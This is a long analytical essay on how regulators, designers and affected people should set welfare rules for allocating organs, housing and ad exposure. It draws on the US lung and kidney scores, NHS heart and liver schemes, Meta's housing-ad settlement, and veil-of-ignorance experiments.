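Efficiency also differs in kind from the other large parts. Living near the donor doesn't make B worse off than A, nor does it mean he gains more from the lungs. Under any of the welfare rules, his points for living nearby have to be justified by benefits to somebody, such as patients who get lungs that would have gone to waste during a long search. The simulations showed shorter journeys but no fall in deaths. HRSA's representative thought the estimated changes in mortality were small enough to be partly speculative. That is fair, but the hoped-for benefits are partly speculative too.

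Cutting the other weights in proportion is one choice among many, though it looks neutral. Neeraj Sinha, who commented on OPTN's proposal in May 2026, objected that patients with blood type O had already lost out when the score began, because the early simulations underestimated the harm to them. OPTN partly corrected this in September 2023 by rescaling their points to 5, and the board's formula has now reduced them to 4.72. Sinha would rather reverse the whole change, but suggested that any increase in efficiency should be taken only from the points for children. That would be a very different judgement about who should lose points for the sake of shorter journeys, and the board gives no reason in its resolution for preferring its own.

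It can be hard to predict whether a rule change will help or hurt a particular group. The two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida argued that the change would hurt older patients with scarred lungs, who may depend on distant donors. But the change also gives less weight to five-year survival, a criterion that counts against older patients, so the net effect on them is uncertain without a simulation that separates results by age and diagnosis.

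### Challenging the lung rule

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patients' group, wrote to HRSA and the board in February to ask when the public could comment. The emergency resolution allowed public comment to be delayed until up to six months after the change took effect. The foundation says the change took effect in May 2026, so patients were commenting on a rule that already applied to them. Sinha thought the six months between the vote and implementation were evidence that there had been no emergency. New software may take that long to prepare, but OPTN could have used the time for a consultation.

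The foundation's letter, signed by seventeen patient groups according to one commenter, got an acknowledgement but no answer. The foundation then resubmitted it through OPTN's formal complaints process. OPTN's record on appeals is poor, but its record on publicity is much better. The board met in a livestreamed session, and OPTN published the votes, the simulations and the registry's warnings, which gave critics most of their evidence. The amendment also expires after twelve months, around May 2027 if the period began in May, unless the board adopts or replaces it. A hospital that disliked a vendor's update would be unlikely to get any of this.

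It will be hard to tell whether the change worked. Out-of-sequence placement had nearly returned to its old level before the new weights applied, so a low figure in 2027 won't show that they caused the improvement. Harm could be equally hard to detect. The registry's representative explained that few candidates die on the list, so a real increase in deaths might not be statistically visible for a long time. Patients who wait longer may also survive until their transplant but be much sicker by then, and the death count wouldn't include them.

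### Regions with a reason to leave

HRSA's representative also said that compliance had declined where the new score had changed allocation most, notably in the Northeast and Midwest, and contrasted these regions with the West, where little had changed. This is only a correlation, but *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some regions to resist.

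In Okada's model, patients and organs arrive at random in each region, patients leave the queue if they wait too long, and each organ suits each waiting patient with the same probability. An organ goes to waste if no compatible patient is waiting when it arrives. Regions that share one list waste fewer organs, because a patient elsewhere can often use an organ that one region would have discarded. Sharing also moves organs from regions with many donors to regions with long queues. Okada shows that if a central body ranks patients purely by medical value, wherever they live, a region with many donors can lose more from this movement than it gains from the reduced waste, and would then be better off on its own.

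Suppose North has 120 patients and 100 donated organs a year, and uses 90 of those organs when it is alone. South has 180 patients and 60 organs, and uses 58. Together they could use 158. A common list could give every patient the same chance, or it could guarantee North the 90 organs it would use alone.

| Arrangement | Transplants in North | Transplants in South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 90 | 58 | 148 |
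| One list, equal chances | 63 | 95 | 158 |
| One list, North guaranteed 90 | 90 | 68 | 158 |

Both common lists produce ten more transplants than separate lists. But North loses 27 transplants under equal chances, so it has a reason to leave. If it does, the total falls to 148 and South loses 37. A regulator that looks only at totals that assume everyone takes part would overlook this risk.

Okada's remedy is to find the allocation with the highest total welfare among those that leave no region worse off than it would be alone. The result is a single fixed priority list. A lottery places each patient in a tier when they register, and the ranking involves no chance after that.

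The guarantee has a moral drawback. In the example, a patient in North keeps a 75% chance of a transplant while an equally sick patient in South has 38%, only because of where they live. Neither the utilitarian nor the prioritarian rule counts a person's address as a reason to give them less. The guarantee makes most sense where members can leave, as countries could leave Eurotransplant, which runs a common list for several countries. A national regulator that can require everyone to take part has less reason to accept such an inequality permanently.

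Yet people who can't leave a scheme can sometimes evade it. A procurement organisation that places lungs with a nearby hospital out of turn has, in effect, withdrawn them from the common list. A regulator that expects this can enforce the list or give the losing regions more of the gains, perhaps temporarily.

The model has only one type of organ, and its main results assume that all patients leave the queue at the same rate. Without such assumptions, Okada can't guarantee that the method finds the best list. Even then, a common list can always be arranged so that no region is worse off than with separate lists, although that arrangement may not be the fairest one. This is because the common list can copy the separate lists and then use the organs they would have wasted.

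### Children's hearts in Britain

OPTN's board changed the lung score within two months of HRSA's analysis. British children who needed a heart waited much longer for a change in their favour. NHS Blood and Transplant both designs the organ schemes and sets the policy that hospitals must follow. Its 2019 appeal for families to talk about donation, *Nearly a quarter of children waiting for an organ transplant*, said that young patients waited more than two and a half times as long as adults for an urgent heart. A shortage of small donors explains part of the gap, because a heart has to fit the recipient.

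The offering rules explain another part. Under the old policy, most hearts from donors aged 16 or over went first to adults in the two most urgent categories, "super-urgent" and "urgent", and then to children and small adults in the same categories. A teenager big enough for an adult's heart therefore waited behind adults who were no more urgent than she was.

In December 2023, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) removed a limit on the height difference between donor and recipient so that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London could accept more adult hearts. NHSBT's *Paediatric Access to Adult Donor Hearts* reviews the change, which applied to the non-urgent part of the allocation sequence and so didn't move urgent children ahead of anyone.

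Doctors at the same hospital then asked for a wider review. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) reports that 19% of children listed for an urgent heart between April 2018 and March 2023 had died within a year, compared with 12% of adults. Deaths were more common among the youngest and smallest children, who usually can't take an adult's heart. The group hoped these children would benefit indirectly, because older children who got adult hearts would leave more small hearts for them. Rushton (2025), an NHSBT statistician whose figures informed the review, found that one-year survival after a transplant was above 80% in every age group, with no significant difference between the groups. Giving more hearts to children would therefore not obviously waste any.

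The group considered applying the existing sequence for children's hearts to adult hearts too. This would have been easy to program, but it would have put urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults, which the group considered unfair. Another option was to merge the adult and child lists and rank patients by waiting time. Hearts would no longer have been offered within local zones first, so they would have travelled further. This would probably have required more flights than were available, and more of the hearts might have worked poorly at first. The group also had to consider equality law, and concluded that a scheme may use age if there is a clinical justification.

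It recommended simulations before any change, and statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) still intended to run them at the time. It also advised NHSBT to "aim high", because changes to the offering system take so long that a quick fix might delay a better one. But some members feared that a larger project would come too late for the children already waiting. Both concerns were reasonable, and both arose because the system is slow to change. If a regulator could change a sequence in a week and reverse it in another, it could try the simple option first.

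NHSBT announced on 2 December 2026 that it would give children much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week. By then, urgently ill children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgently ill adults. The decision followed criticism from doctors and families, and debates in Parliament in late November. According to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026), urgently ill children will often be at the top of the list, and NHSBT expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third.

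Some adults will lose out as a result. If 30 children a year had been getting hearts, an increase of a third would mean ten more children getting them and ten fewer adults, unless surgeons can use hearts that they used to decline. That may well be right, because children had the higher death rate and, on a whole-life view, are worse off because they have lived less. But if the new order puts urgent children ahead of super-urgent adults, it does what the working group called unfair the year before, and NHSBT would owe those adults an explanation.

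Political pressure seems to have helped here by pushing NHSBT to act on evidence it had held for years. It won't help every group equally. Few politicians will speak against sick children, while a 35-year-old with a rare bile duct disease has a much harder time getting attention. The liver scheme's revision has also been slow. Pressure also focuses on the people who are easiest to see. In the American lung case, the pressure came largely from the government's concern about compliance and lawsuits, and nobody could name the patients who might die because of the new weights.

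### A standard that a company can meet by leveling down

A regulator can set a target instead of writing the rule, and let a company decide how to meet it. The US Department of Justice did this in 2022, when it settled a discrimination case over housing adverts on Meta's platforms. An advertiser's budget buys a limited number of views, and Meta's software selects who sees the advert. Before the settlement, researchers had found that the software skewed who saw housing and job adverts by race and gender, even when the advertiser had not asked for this.

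Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the settlement measures the skew. For each group g, the eligible share e is the group's share of all advert views among the users an advert could target, over the past 30 days. The delivered share d is its share of the views of this advert. Then

variance = ½ × Σ |e − d|

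with the sum taken over the groups. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but women get 60% of the views, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. For housing adverts with at least 1,000 views, Meta has to keep the variance at or below 10% by gender for 91.7% of adverts, and by estimated race for 81%.

The formula contains only shares, so helping one group and harming another can give the same result. Suppose 600 women and 400 men each see an advert for a flat once. Meta could bring the variance to zero by showing it to 200 more men, or it could level down by showing it to 200 fewer women. Showing the advert to 100 men once each and to one woman 100 times would also bring the variance to zero, because the settlement counts views rather than people.

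Meta can also choose which adverts to correct. Each advert counts equally toward the 81%, however many views it has. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using a sample of nearly 33,000 political adverts with about 1.3 billion views in total. If a platform left out a random 19% of these adverts, about 19% of the views would go uncorrected, but if it left out the 19% with the most views, about 79% would. They showed that Meta could leave out its most-viewed adverts and still comply, not that it does.

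To test what Meta's system does, the researchers ran 36 pairs of identical adverts, each with a budget of $20 for a day. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing, because the system applies to adverts that the advertiser labels that way. The adverts were really for products and services such as hair products, golf and university courses, because leaving the label off a genuine housing advert would have broken Meta's rules.

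The system reduced the skew. Variance by race fell from above 10% in all 18 tests to below 10% in every test and below 5% in 15 of them. But the average number of people who saw an advert fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching a thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product advert, which the software tended to show to Black women, the system leveled down by showing the advert less to both groups.

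The tests were small, and each pair was split between two audiences so that it wouldn't compete with itself, so other advertisers' bids may explain some of the difference. People presumably saw other adverts in place of the ones they missed, but a family looking for a flat gains little from an advert for shoes.

An outside reviewer checks Meta's compliance every four months. Meta proposes the reviewer, with the Justice Department's consent, and pays it. The reviewer recalculates the variance from figures that Meta supplies. It receives no information about costs and runs no test adverts, so it could confirm that Meta had met every target without learning that fewer people were seeing the adverts.

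Imana and colleagues avoided this loss by dividing an advertiser's budget between demographic groups. More people in every group saw the adverts, at a lower cost than under Meta's system. The researchers recommend that future rules measure the number of people reached, check large and small adverts separately, and address leveling down explicitly. For an allocator of homes or organs, the matching safeguard would be a minimum number of homes filled or organs used, alongside any equality target.

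Meta has voluntarily extended its system to adverts for jobs and credit. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert, the variance stayed above 10%, much as it did with no correction. The same software can evidently apply a weaker standard where no regulator has set one.

### What the regulator measures

Choosing a better statistic also involves a judgement about welfare. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two simple ways for a public agency to ration a scarce good. Under strict ranking, the agency serves everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, while under weighted shares it gives each category a fixed fraction of the supply.

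They then measure how unequally two groups fare by subtracting one group's chance of being served from the other's, or by dividing one chance by the other. If 40% of one group and 1% of another get housing, the gap is 39 percentage points and the ratio is 40. If a slightly larger budget raises the figures to 41% and 2%, the gap is still 39 points, but the ratio falls to about 20. A regulator would therefore report no progress using the gap, but a halving of inequality using the ratio.

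Moon and Guha applied this to shelter data from a large North American city, assuming the city could house 5% of the people in its shelters. If families had strict priority over single adults, 5.5% of refugee claimants would get housing, compared with 4.4% of other people, because refugee claimants were more likely to be in families. The gap is only about one percentage point, but refugee claimants would be 26% more likely to get a home. If families got 70% of the homes and single adults 30%, refugee claimants would be 13% more likely to get one.

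Moon and Guha think planners tend to look at the difference between two groups' chances of getting housing, while applicants experience something closer to the ratio. They may be right, but the ratio can exaggerate the disparity when hardly anyone is housed. If one group's chance is 0.1% and the other's is 0.2%, the second is twice as high, but almost everyone in both groups is still homeless. Publishing both figures, along with the number of people housed, would be sensible. Neither figure shows whether the priority was justified. If families in shelters really are worse off than single adults, a prioritarian would expect the groups with more families to do better.

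Fixed shares can also waste goods. In Moon and Guha's simplest version, whatever a category can't use goes to nobody. If a city reserved 70 of 100 flats for families and only 50 families applied, 20 flats would stand empty while single adults slept in shelters. This is a clear case of leveling down, though many real schemes avoid it by passing on whatever is left over.

A fixed share can even reverse the priority it was meant to give. With 100 flats, 400 families and 600 single adults, a family's chance under the 70:30 split is 17.5% and a single adult's is 5%. If the mix changes to 800 families and 200 single adults, a family's chance under the same rule falls to 8.75% and a single adult's rises to 15%. A regulator that revises its rules as slowly as NHSBT revised the heart sequence could leave the priority reversed for years. The regulator could avoid this by fixing the ratio between the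 two chances, here 3.5 to 1, and letting the number of flats for each category depend on who applies.

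## Asking the people who may be denied

The 3.5 to 1 ratio matters most to the families and single adults in the shelters, but a regulator could set it without asking any of them. A hospital or a software firm could do the same, since operators, designers and regulators are rarely waiting for the scarce good themselves.

A public body can survey recipients before choosing a rule, ask about the rule on the application form, publish a draft for comment, or reserve seats for recipients on the board, which is the only one of these options that gives them a vote. A survey of a random sample shows how opinion divides among the people affected. Public comment is better at finding harms that the designers missed, because people who suffer under a rule have a reason to write.

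Recipients have a conflict of interest that most operators don't. The man of 68 would prefer a rule that ignores years far in the future, while the woman of 30 would prefer one that counts them all. One way to avoid this conflict is to ask people which rule they favor before they know how it would affect them.

### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would have in it. Harsanyi had proposed a similar thought experiment in 1955, but *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) recounts that the two drew very different conclusions. Harsanyi reasoned that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would want the highest expected welfare, which leads to the utilitarian rule. Rawls thought people would guard against the worst position. Critics asked how either of them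 could know what all rational people would accept.

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, put the question to 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant played in a group of four, with each player harvesting trees from a separate field and an AI assistant that could add to anyone's harvest. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Some fields had more trees than others, and participants earned a larger bonus for a larger harvest, up to £1.50.

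Participants chose whether the assistant would collect as many trees as possible or collect trees for whoever was "most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Collecting as many as possible meant helping players in the dense fields, who were already ahead. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and the rest chose afterwards.

Most people behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst off. Gabriel and McKee (2023), two of the researchers, describe a chart in *How can we build human values into AI?* that shows almost 75% doing so, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their field. The second figure is doubtful because they also describe the shorter bar as about half the height of the other. The paper reports odds ratios rather than percentages. If half of the informed participants chose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that 72%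 of those behind the veil did.

| Study | Version of the game | People analysed | Choosing to help the worst off | Standing by a choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Described in text | 209 | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | The same, with more people | 776 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | Played live with an avatar | 707 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Participants knew the others were bots | 213 | 4.5 | Not significant |
| 5 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 196 | Not significant | Not significant |

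The two large studies are the best guide, and they found much smaller effects on the choice of principle than the first study did. Gabriel and McKee wrote that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but in the fifth it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

For the last column, the researchers assigned each participant a random field after the round and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. They were most interested in people whose principle had just helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30% of those who chose knowing their field. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% and 33%.

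This doesn't show that the veil made anyone more committed. A player who knew she had a sparse field could choose help for the worst off out of self-interest, so she would have had reason to switch when she moved to a dense one. Players behind the veil couldn't choose it for that reason. Players also lost nothing by standing by a principle, because the extra round never took place.

The researchers also tested whether people behind the veil were simply afraid of getting the worst field. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5% of the variation in their choices, and political views explained 2.5% or 1%, depending on the scale. Whether they mentioned fairness or equality when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. This comparison overstates the role of fairness, since people explained their choice just after making it and were close to restating it. The fourth study's result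 is also hard to explain by fairness, because the veil made participants more likely to help the worst off even though they knew they were playing with bots, which nobody can treat unfairly.

### Other options and other wordings

An office that wanted to set γ would learn little from the harvesting game. Weidinger and colleagues call the principle of helping the worst off prioritarian, but they also describe it as maximising the minimum outcome, which is maximin. Participants who wanted γ at 1 and those who wanted maximin might therefore both have chosen that principle.

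The game also left out a kind of rule that had found support in earlier experiments. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment in which Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered 34 groups of five students four rules for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with a guaranteed minimum, or maximise the average with a cap on inequality. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of 15 selects Q for Ada, Ben and Cleo, because P leaves Ada at 10 and Q has a higher total than R. With a minimum of 25, the same rule selects R. The cap is more dangerous because, if the gap between best and worst off could be no more than 10, it would forbid all three allocations but allow an office to leave everyone at 25, which is leveling down from R.

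The 2026 researchers repeated that experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents' judgements could differ from people's and depended on the model and the language of the instructions. A housing office therefore can't substitute a language model's answers for those of its applicants.

Wording may affect people's choices too. In Weidinger and colleagues' fifth study, participants saw charts of the outcomes without a verbal description of the principles, and the veil had no significant effect. The sample was small enough to miss a moderate effect, but the words "most disadvantaged" may account for part of the veil's effect when the principles are described.

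The role a survey gives people can also change their answers. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to act as a manager choosing one drink for two guests with different tastes. Maximin described their choices best. When participants were instead told to choose as players themselves, their choices moved toward maximizing total welfare. Asking applicants what a good housing office should do might therefore produce a different rule from asking what they would want as applicants.

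Moving from Q to R raises the worst-off person's welfare by a quarter but cuts total welfare by almost a third. A survey could tell a random half of its respondents only about the gain and the other half only about the loss. If the two halves gave very different answers, the office would have learned that people had no settled view on that trade-off.

The veil of ignorance also doesn't always lead people to favour the worst off. Weidinger and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Huang, Greene and Bazerman in which it led people to favour the greater good. That makes sense in cases like the car crash with four people at risk, because someone who might be any of the four is safer if the car minimises expected deaths.

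Philosophers also disagree about what people behind the veil should consider. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) discusses Lara Buchak's version of the veil argument, in which people consider their attitudes to risk and choose a rule that weights each person by rank, from worst off to best off. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the worst off, 0.3 for the next and 0.2 for the best off. Q then scores highest with 39, compared with 38 for P and 29.5 for R. Equal weights would select P, and putting all the weight on the worst off would select R. More cautious people behind the veil would give more weight to the worst off. But it is hard to see why a patient's chance of getting a liver should depend on other people's attitudes to risk.

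Even a perfect survey would measure only people's preferences. If 75% of people want to help the worst off, the other 25% are still owed a reason for that choice, and Weidinger and colleagues accept that their evidence can't settle the moral question. In Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI*, the researchers call the work a proof of concept with relatively few online participants in the United Kingdom. No participant risked losing more than a small bonus, and people waiting for a home or an organ might choose differently.

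### Asking about the objective itself

An allocator usually asks applicants what they need and not what the system should aim for. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking both. In their main example, people care about what they receive and may also dislike inequality. The value of an allocation to one person is then

own benefit − α × shortfall − β × lead

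A person's shortfall is the total amount by which others are ahead of them, divided by the number of others. Their lead is calculated the same way from those who are behind. Each person supplies an α and a β, and the designer chooses the allocation with the largest total value. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo all answer 0.3 for α and 0.1 for β.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total benefit | 150 | 140 | 95 |
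| Total value, counting dislike of inequality | 118 | 120 | 89 |

The designer would have chosen P but now chooses Q. Shirali and colleagues judge such a change by three figures. The loss is the fall in total benefit, which is 10 here. The gain is the rise in total value, which is 2. The individual tradeoff is the old benefit divided by the new one for the person the change hurts most. Here that person is Cleo, and the figure is 90/70, or about 1.29.

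They prove that the loss, relative to the total, grows at most in proportion to how much people dislike inequality, however many people take part. But the individual tradeoff can grow in proportion to the number of participants, so a small overall loss could include a very large one for somebody. The gain can never be negative, because the new allocation is by definition the best one on the measure used to calculate the gain. A large gain shows that the old objective left out something people said they cared about, but it isn't independent evidence that their lives went better.

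Shirali and colleagues concentrate on values of α and β below one half, which prevents leveling down. Taking one unit from anybody lowers total benefit by 1, but it always reduces the welfare lost to people's dislike of inequality by less than 1.

The limit also makes exaggeration harder. If only Ada minds inequality and she honestly answers 0.3, P beats Q by 132 to 128. If she answered 0.6, Q would win by 116 to 114 and her own welfare would double to 20. No answer below 0.5 would get her that result. In other cases, a smaller exaggeration could be enough. Shirali and colleagues discuss designs that encourage honest answers.

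The designer keeps considerable power under this method, because someone still has to choose which objectives appear on the form and decide that the answers are simply added together. The designer could also ask applicants how much they care about what other people receive, but this would let in prejudice as well as altruism.

The seemingly simpler method of asking people to choose between pairs of applicants can miss a concern for equality altogether. For example, a woman asked who should get each of two flats might want the two applicants to get one each, but slightly favour one of them because he is her cousin. If she is asked about one flat at a time, her concern for equality favours neither applicant, because it depends on who gets the other flat, so her answers show only the favouritism. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) works through a case of this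 kind, in which a model with no egalitarian priority explains the answers perfectly. A system that learned from her answers could give her cousin both flats.

### The American kidney score

The redesign of kidney allocation in the United States combined several kinds of consultation. OPTN wanted to replace the current rules, which draw hard boundaries between classes of candidates, with a points score like the one used for lungs. *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists ten attributes that would earn points, including medical urgency, waiting time, being a child, having once donated an organ, being hard to match and living near the donor.

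In autumn 2021 OPTN's kidney committee released an exercise that let the wider transplant community say which attributes mattered most. The committee also drew on focus groups of patients and of organ procurement organisations. It used the results to draft a first set of weights, which it then sent for simulation.

In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate one year from over six hours to about 15 seconds. Testing a thousand policies for a year each now takes about four hours instead of about 250 days. This let them search thousands of policies for ones that balanced the committee's goals, and they built a website where members could explore the results. A patient on the committee could try a weight and see its effect instead of accepting an expert's word. In *Interactive visualizations now available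 as part of policy development*, UNOS announced similar tools to help the public understand the proposed scores.

The simulations were fast but incomplete. The scientific registry compared nine versions of its model and found that none could reliably predict how long kidneys would spend in cold storage, which affects whether surgeons will use them. The goals also limited what people could ask for. Several were to keep a group's priority close to its existing level, and the goals for children and past living donors were to give each group a priority similar to the other's.

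OPTN published seven papers on the project for public comment between August 2021 and January 2025. HRSA then paused all new work on such scores from 1 July 2025, until OPTN had dealt with organs placed out of sequence. According to minutes from OPTN (2025), one committee member was disappointed and thought both efforts could continue together. The pause also stopped work on a proposal to give children more priority for some kidneys from young donors, because the committee had made it part of the larger project. The community had supported and expected that proposal.

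By November 2025 the committee had turned to smaller tasks such as patient education (OPTN, 2025). In spring 2026 the board reported that contractor changes and funding interruptions had slowed its work (OPTN), and there was no public sign of a restart by early December. HRSA had a reasonable case for wanting people to follow the existing rules before it allowed new ones. Still, four years of consultation have not changed who gets a kidney, and the patients who took part had no power over whether the result would take effect.

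### What the liver patients asked for

British liver patients criticised a formula that was already in use. In a joint response to NHSBT's review of the national liver scheme, sent in April 2025 and published by PSC Support, seven patient organisations accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list. But they complained that patients couldn't tell how much each factor counted, and that the score ignored the poor quality of life some people had while they waited.

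The organisations wanted the calculation to be open and peer-reviewed, and the score to include quality of life. They also wanted NHSBT to reconsider the weight given to age and the five-year limit on benefit. They asked that patients take part in continued monitoring and that the review committee publish the results of its consultation.

Most of this concerned the welfare scale and how to check it, and none of it required patients to choose a value of γ. On both subjects, patients had evidence that the designers lacked. One patient described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. Another, who received a liver at 27, had planned a suicide in case life on the waiting list got any worse.

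The request for openness is modest. *Kidney Offering Scheme Tier A Simulations*, a 2026 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), begins with a plain summary of how the British kidney algorithm ranks people. In it, NHSBT acknowledges that since a change in 2024, some patients have overtaken others who had waited longer or were more disadvantaged. A similar account of the liver scheme could help liver patients.

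### Who answers

The four patients quoted in the joint response had their transplants at 27, 39, 41 and 46. At least three of the seven organisations represent people with a particular liver disease, and none is specifically for people with alcohol-related liver disease, a common reason for a transplant. The organisations' complaints about age may well be right. But if NHSBT counted more of the years after surgery, some patients in their sixties would move down the list, and none of the testimonials came from such a patient. Another 103 people signed the response in the week it was open.

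Most replies to a consultation can come from a small, well-organised group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people on a list have a rare disease with an active charity. If 30% of them reply and only 2% of the others do, they supply 30 of the 48 replies. Professional bodies have an even greater advantage because they have staff to read long policy papers, which someone on dialysis may not have the energy to do. AOPO, which represents organ procurement organisations, supported a points score for kidneys in its comments and urged OPTN to consider all the relevant factors. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* warns that professionals' judgements don't always reflect what patients and the public expect of a fair system.

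A public body can correct for some of this by inviting a random sample of the list, paying people for their time and weighting the replies to match the list. It should also ask people who might need the good later, since they will live under the rule too. But if it counts the weighted replies as votes, the 900 can outvote the 100, even if the 100 are much sicker.

Comments are more useful as evidence than as votes. If one patient reports that the score misses a serious symptom, a designer can check whether it does, and the answer doesn't depend on how many people complained. Questions like the size of γ can't be checked this way, so the body deciding them has to consider how each group would fare and give its reasons to those who lose.

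Board seats give patients more leverage than comments do, at least where the law protects those seats. In March 2026 OPTN's board fell below the patient and donor representation the law requires and couldn't take formal votes until it restored the balance (OPTN, 2026). But a few members can't speak for everyone on the list. A kidney patient who has waited eight years and a parent whose child joined last week may want opposite things from the same score.

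## How to divide the choice

The people affected by an allocation can't each set the welfare rule, and no operator, designer or regulator is well placed to set all of it alone. Operators, designers and regulators can share the choice, though, and the debate about driverless cars offers a model. That debate mostly compared one mandatory setting with letting each passenger choose, an option Contissa and colleagues explored. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous vehicles and ethical settings*, argues for a hybrid in which the law mandates a default setting and passengers get limited control over it.

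The argument draws on research into choice architecture, which is the way options are presented and how that affects what people choose. The best-known example is the default, which most people leave unchanged. A mandated default would govern most cars, even if passengers could change it. The limits would rule out the most selfish settings but leave passengers some room to act on strong convictions.

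The hybrid still makes sense for an allocator, but a housing officer has no personal stake in the outcome, so her knowledge or her mandate has to justify her control. Unlike a passenger, she should therefore have to give a reason for changing the setting.

The default also matters more here than in a car. A passenger who leaves the dial alone accepts the default for herself and whoever her car might hit, but an officer who does so applies it to everyone on the list. If 19 out of 20 equally large offices keep the default, whoever chose it has set the rule for 95% of applicants, so the choice shouldn't be left to a vendor who just needed to enter a number.

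### A procedure in eight steps

Suppose a public body, such as a council or a national regulator, has to arrange this for an allocator.

1. Name the good and everyone who might receive it. "Housing" could mean an emergency bed, a permanent flat or help with the rent, and the person who gains most from one may gain little from another. The people who need the good may also not have applied. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system for Allegheny County in Pennsylvania that supports proactive outreach for rental assistance. If a group that plainly needs the good hardly ever appears on the list, this step has failed.

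2. Fix and publish the welfare scale, including its zero point. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, recommend deciding first what a value such as fairness means in the setting, and only then choosing a number to measure it. Skipping the first part can do real damage. Baumann recounts how an American algorithm used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their need, so fewer Black patients got the support they needed. It is a bad sign if people with equal scores are obviously not equally badly off, or if an outsider can't reproduce a score from the published scale.

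3. Exclude rules that allow leveling down. The public body can do this before anyone agrees on γ. The warning signs are a usable flat or organ that goes to nobody for no recorded reason, and a gap between groups that narrows while fewer people get anything.

4. Set a permitted range for γ, and a default within it. The range limits how far an office can bend the rule to suit its targets, and the default covers offices that have no view. The range is too wide if two offices can treat the same applicants differently and the public body can't defend both results.

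5. Decide who may move within the range, and on what evidence. This should be a manager who answers for the whole list, not a caseworker with one family in mind. A vote of the local council would be a good reason for a change, as would evidence that local scores rank need but measure gains badly. A missed performance target would not. A new setting should take effect only after a delay, perhaps a month, so that the manager can't pick it to help a family at the top of today's list. If settings still follow the budget, the evidence requirement isn't working.

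6. Record every change and every override. The entry should give the date, the person responsible and the reason, and for an override it should also identify the applicant who lost out. If nobody ever overrides the system, staff may be accepting whatever it proposes. If 40 of a year's 50 overrides cite the same symptom, the scale is missing something, and the public body should add it instead of relying on doctors to notice it each time.

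7. Provide an appeal to somebody other than the original decision-maker. Applicants need to be able to challenge the facts about them and also the rule. A flat that has gone to another family won't come back, so a successful applicant should get priority for the next suitable one. One sign of failure is that nearly all the successful appeals come from people with a charity or a lawyer behind them.

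8. Set a date on which the rule lapses unless somebody renews it, as the American lung amendment does. Otherwise delay always favours the existing rule. Before renewing it, the public body should rerun recent cases, because the mix of applicants may have changed. A renewal with no new figures means that the review has become a formality.

### What a range permits

Every setting of γ from 0.5 to 3 selects Q, even though the weight on a gain to Ada varies widely across that range. Under P, where she has 10 and Cleo has 90, a small gain to Ada counts three times as much as the same gain to Cleo when γ is 0.5, and 729 times as much when γ is 3. A manager limited to this range could therefore hold consultations, gather evidence and log each change to γ without changing who gets what.

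If the regulator extends the range to 4, R becomes possible, and in a move from Q to R, Ben and Cleo lose ten times what Ada gains. Extending the range from 3 to 4 matters more here than all the values between 0.5 and 3, so a regulator should judge a range by the allocations it permits rather than by its width. A regulator who would accept only Q might as well fix γ. One who permits 4 should be ready to defend both Q and R to the people who lose under each.

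The regulator could also describe the required trades in the published rule instead of giving γ, so that a councillor or a patient can argue about them without knowing what γ is. For example, the allocator must be willing to take 20 from Cleo to give Ada 10, but must not take 50 from Ben and Cleo together to give Ada 5. With these three options, the two instructions allow any γ between about 0.41 and 3.4.

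Testing only the two ends of a range isn't enough. Suppose three applicants would have welfare levels of 11, 20 and 100 under one allocation, and 10, 50 and 60 under another. The prioritarian rule selects the first allocation at γ = 0 and γ = 4, but the second at 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. A regulator who checked only 0 and 4 would think the choice of γ within the range made no difference. The first allocation has the larger total and leaves the worst-off person better off, but it leaves the person in the middle much worse off.

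A range also means little until the welfare scale is fixed. If a designer adds 100 to everybody's welfare, the range of 0.5 to 3 permits P as well as Q.

Even with a default inside a sensible range, a small scoring error can change the choice. At a default of 3.3, the rule selects Q, but it would select R if the office scored Ada at 19 under Q instead of 20. At a default of 1, the same error would not change the choice. Welfare scores are rarely accurate to within 5%, so the default should be well away from any value at which the choice changes.

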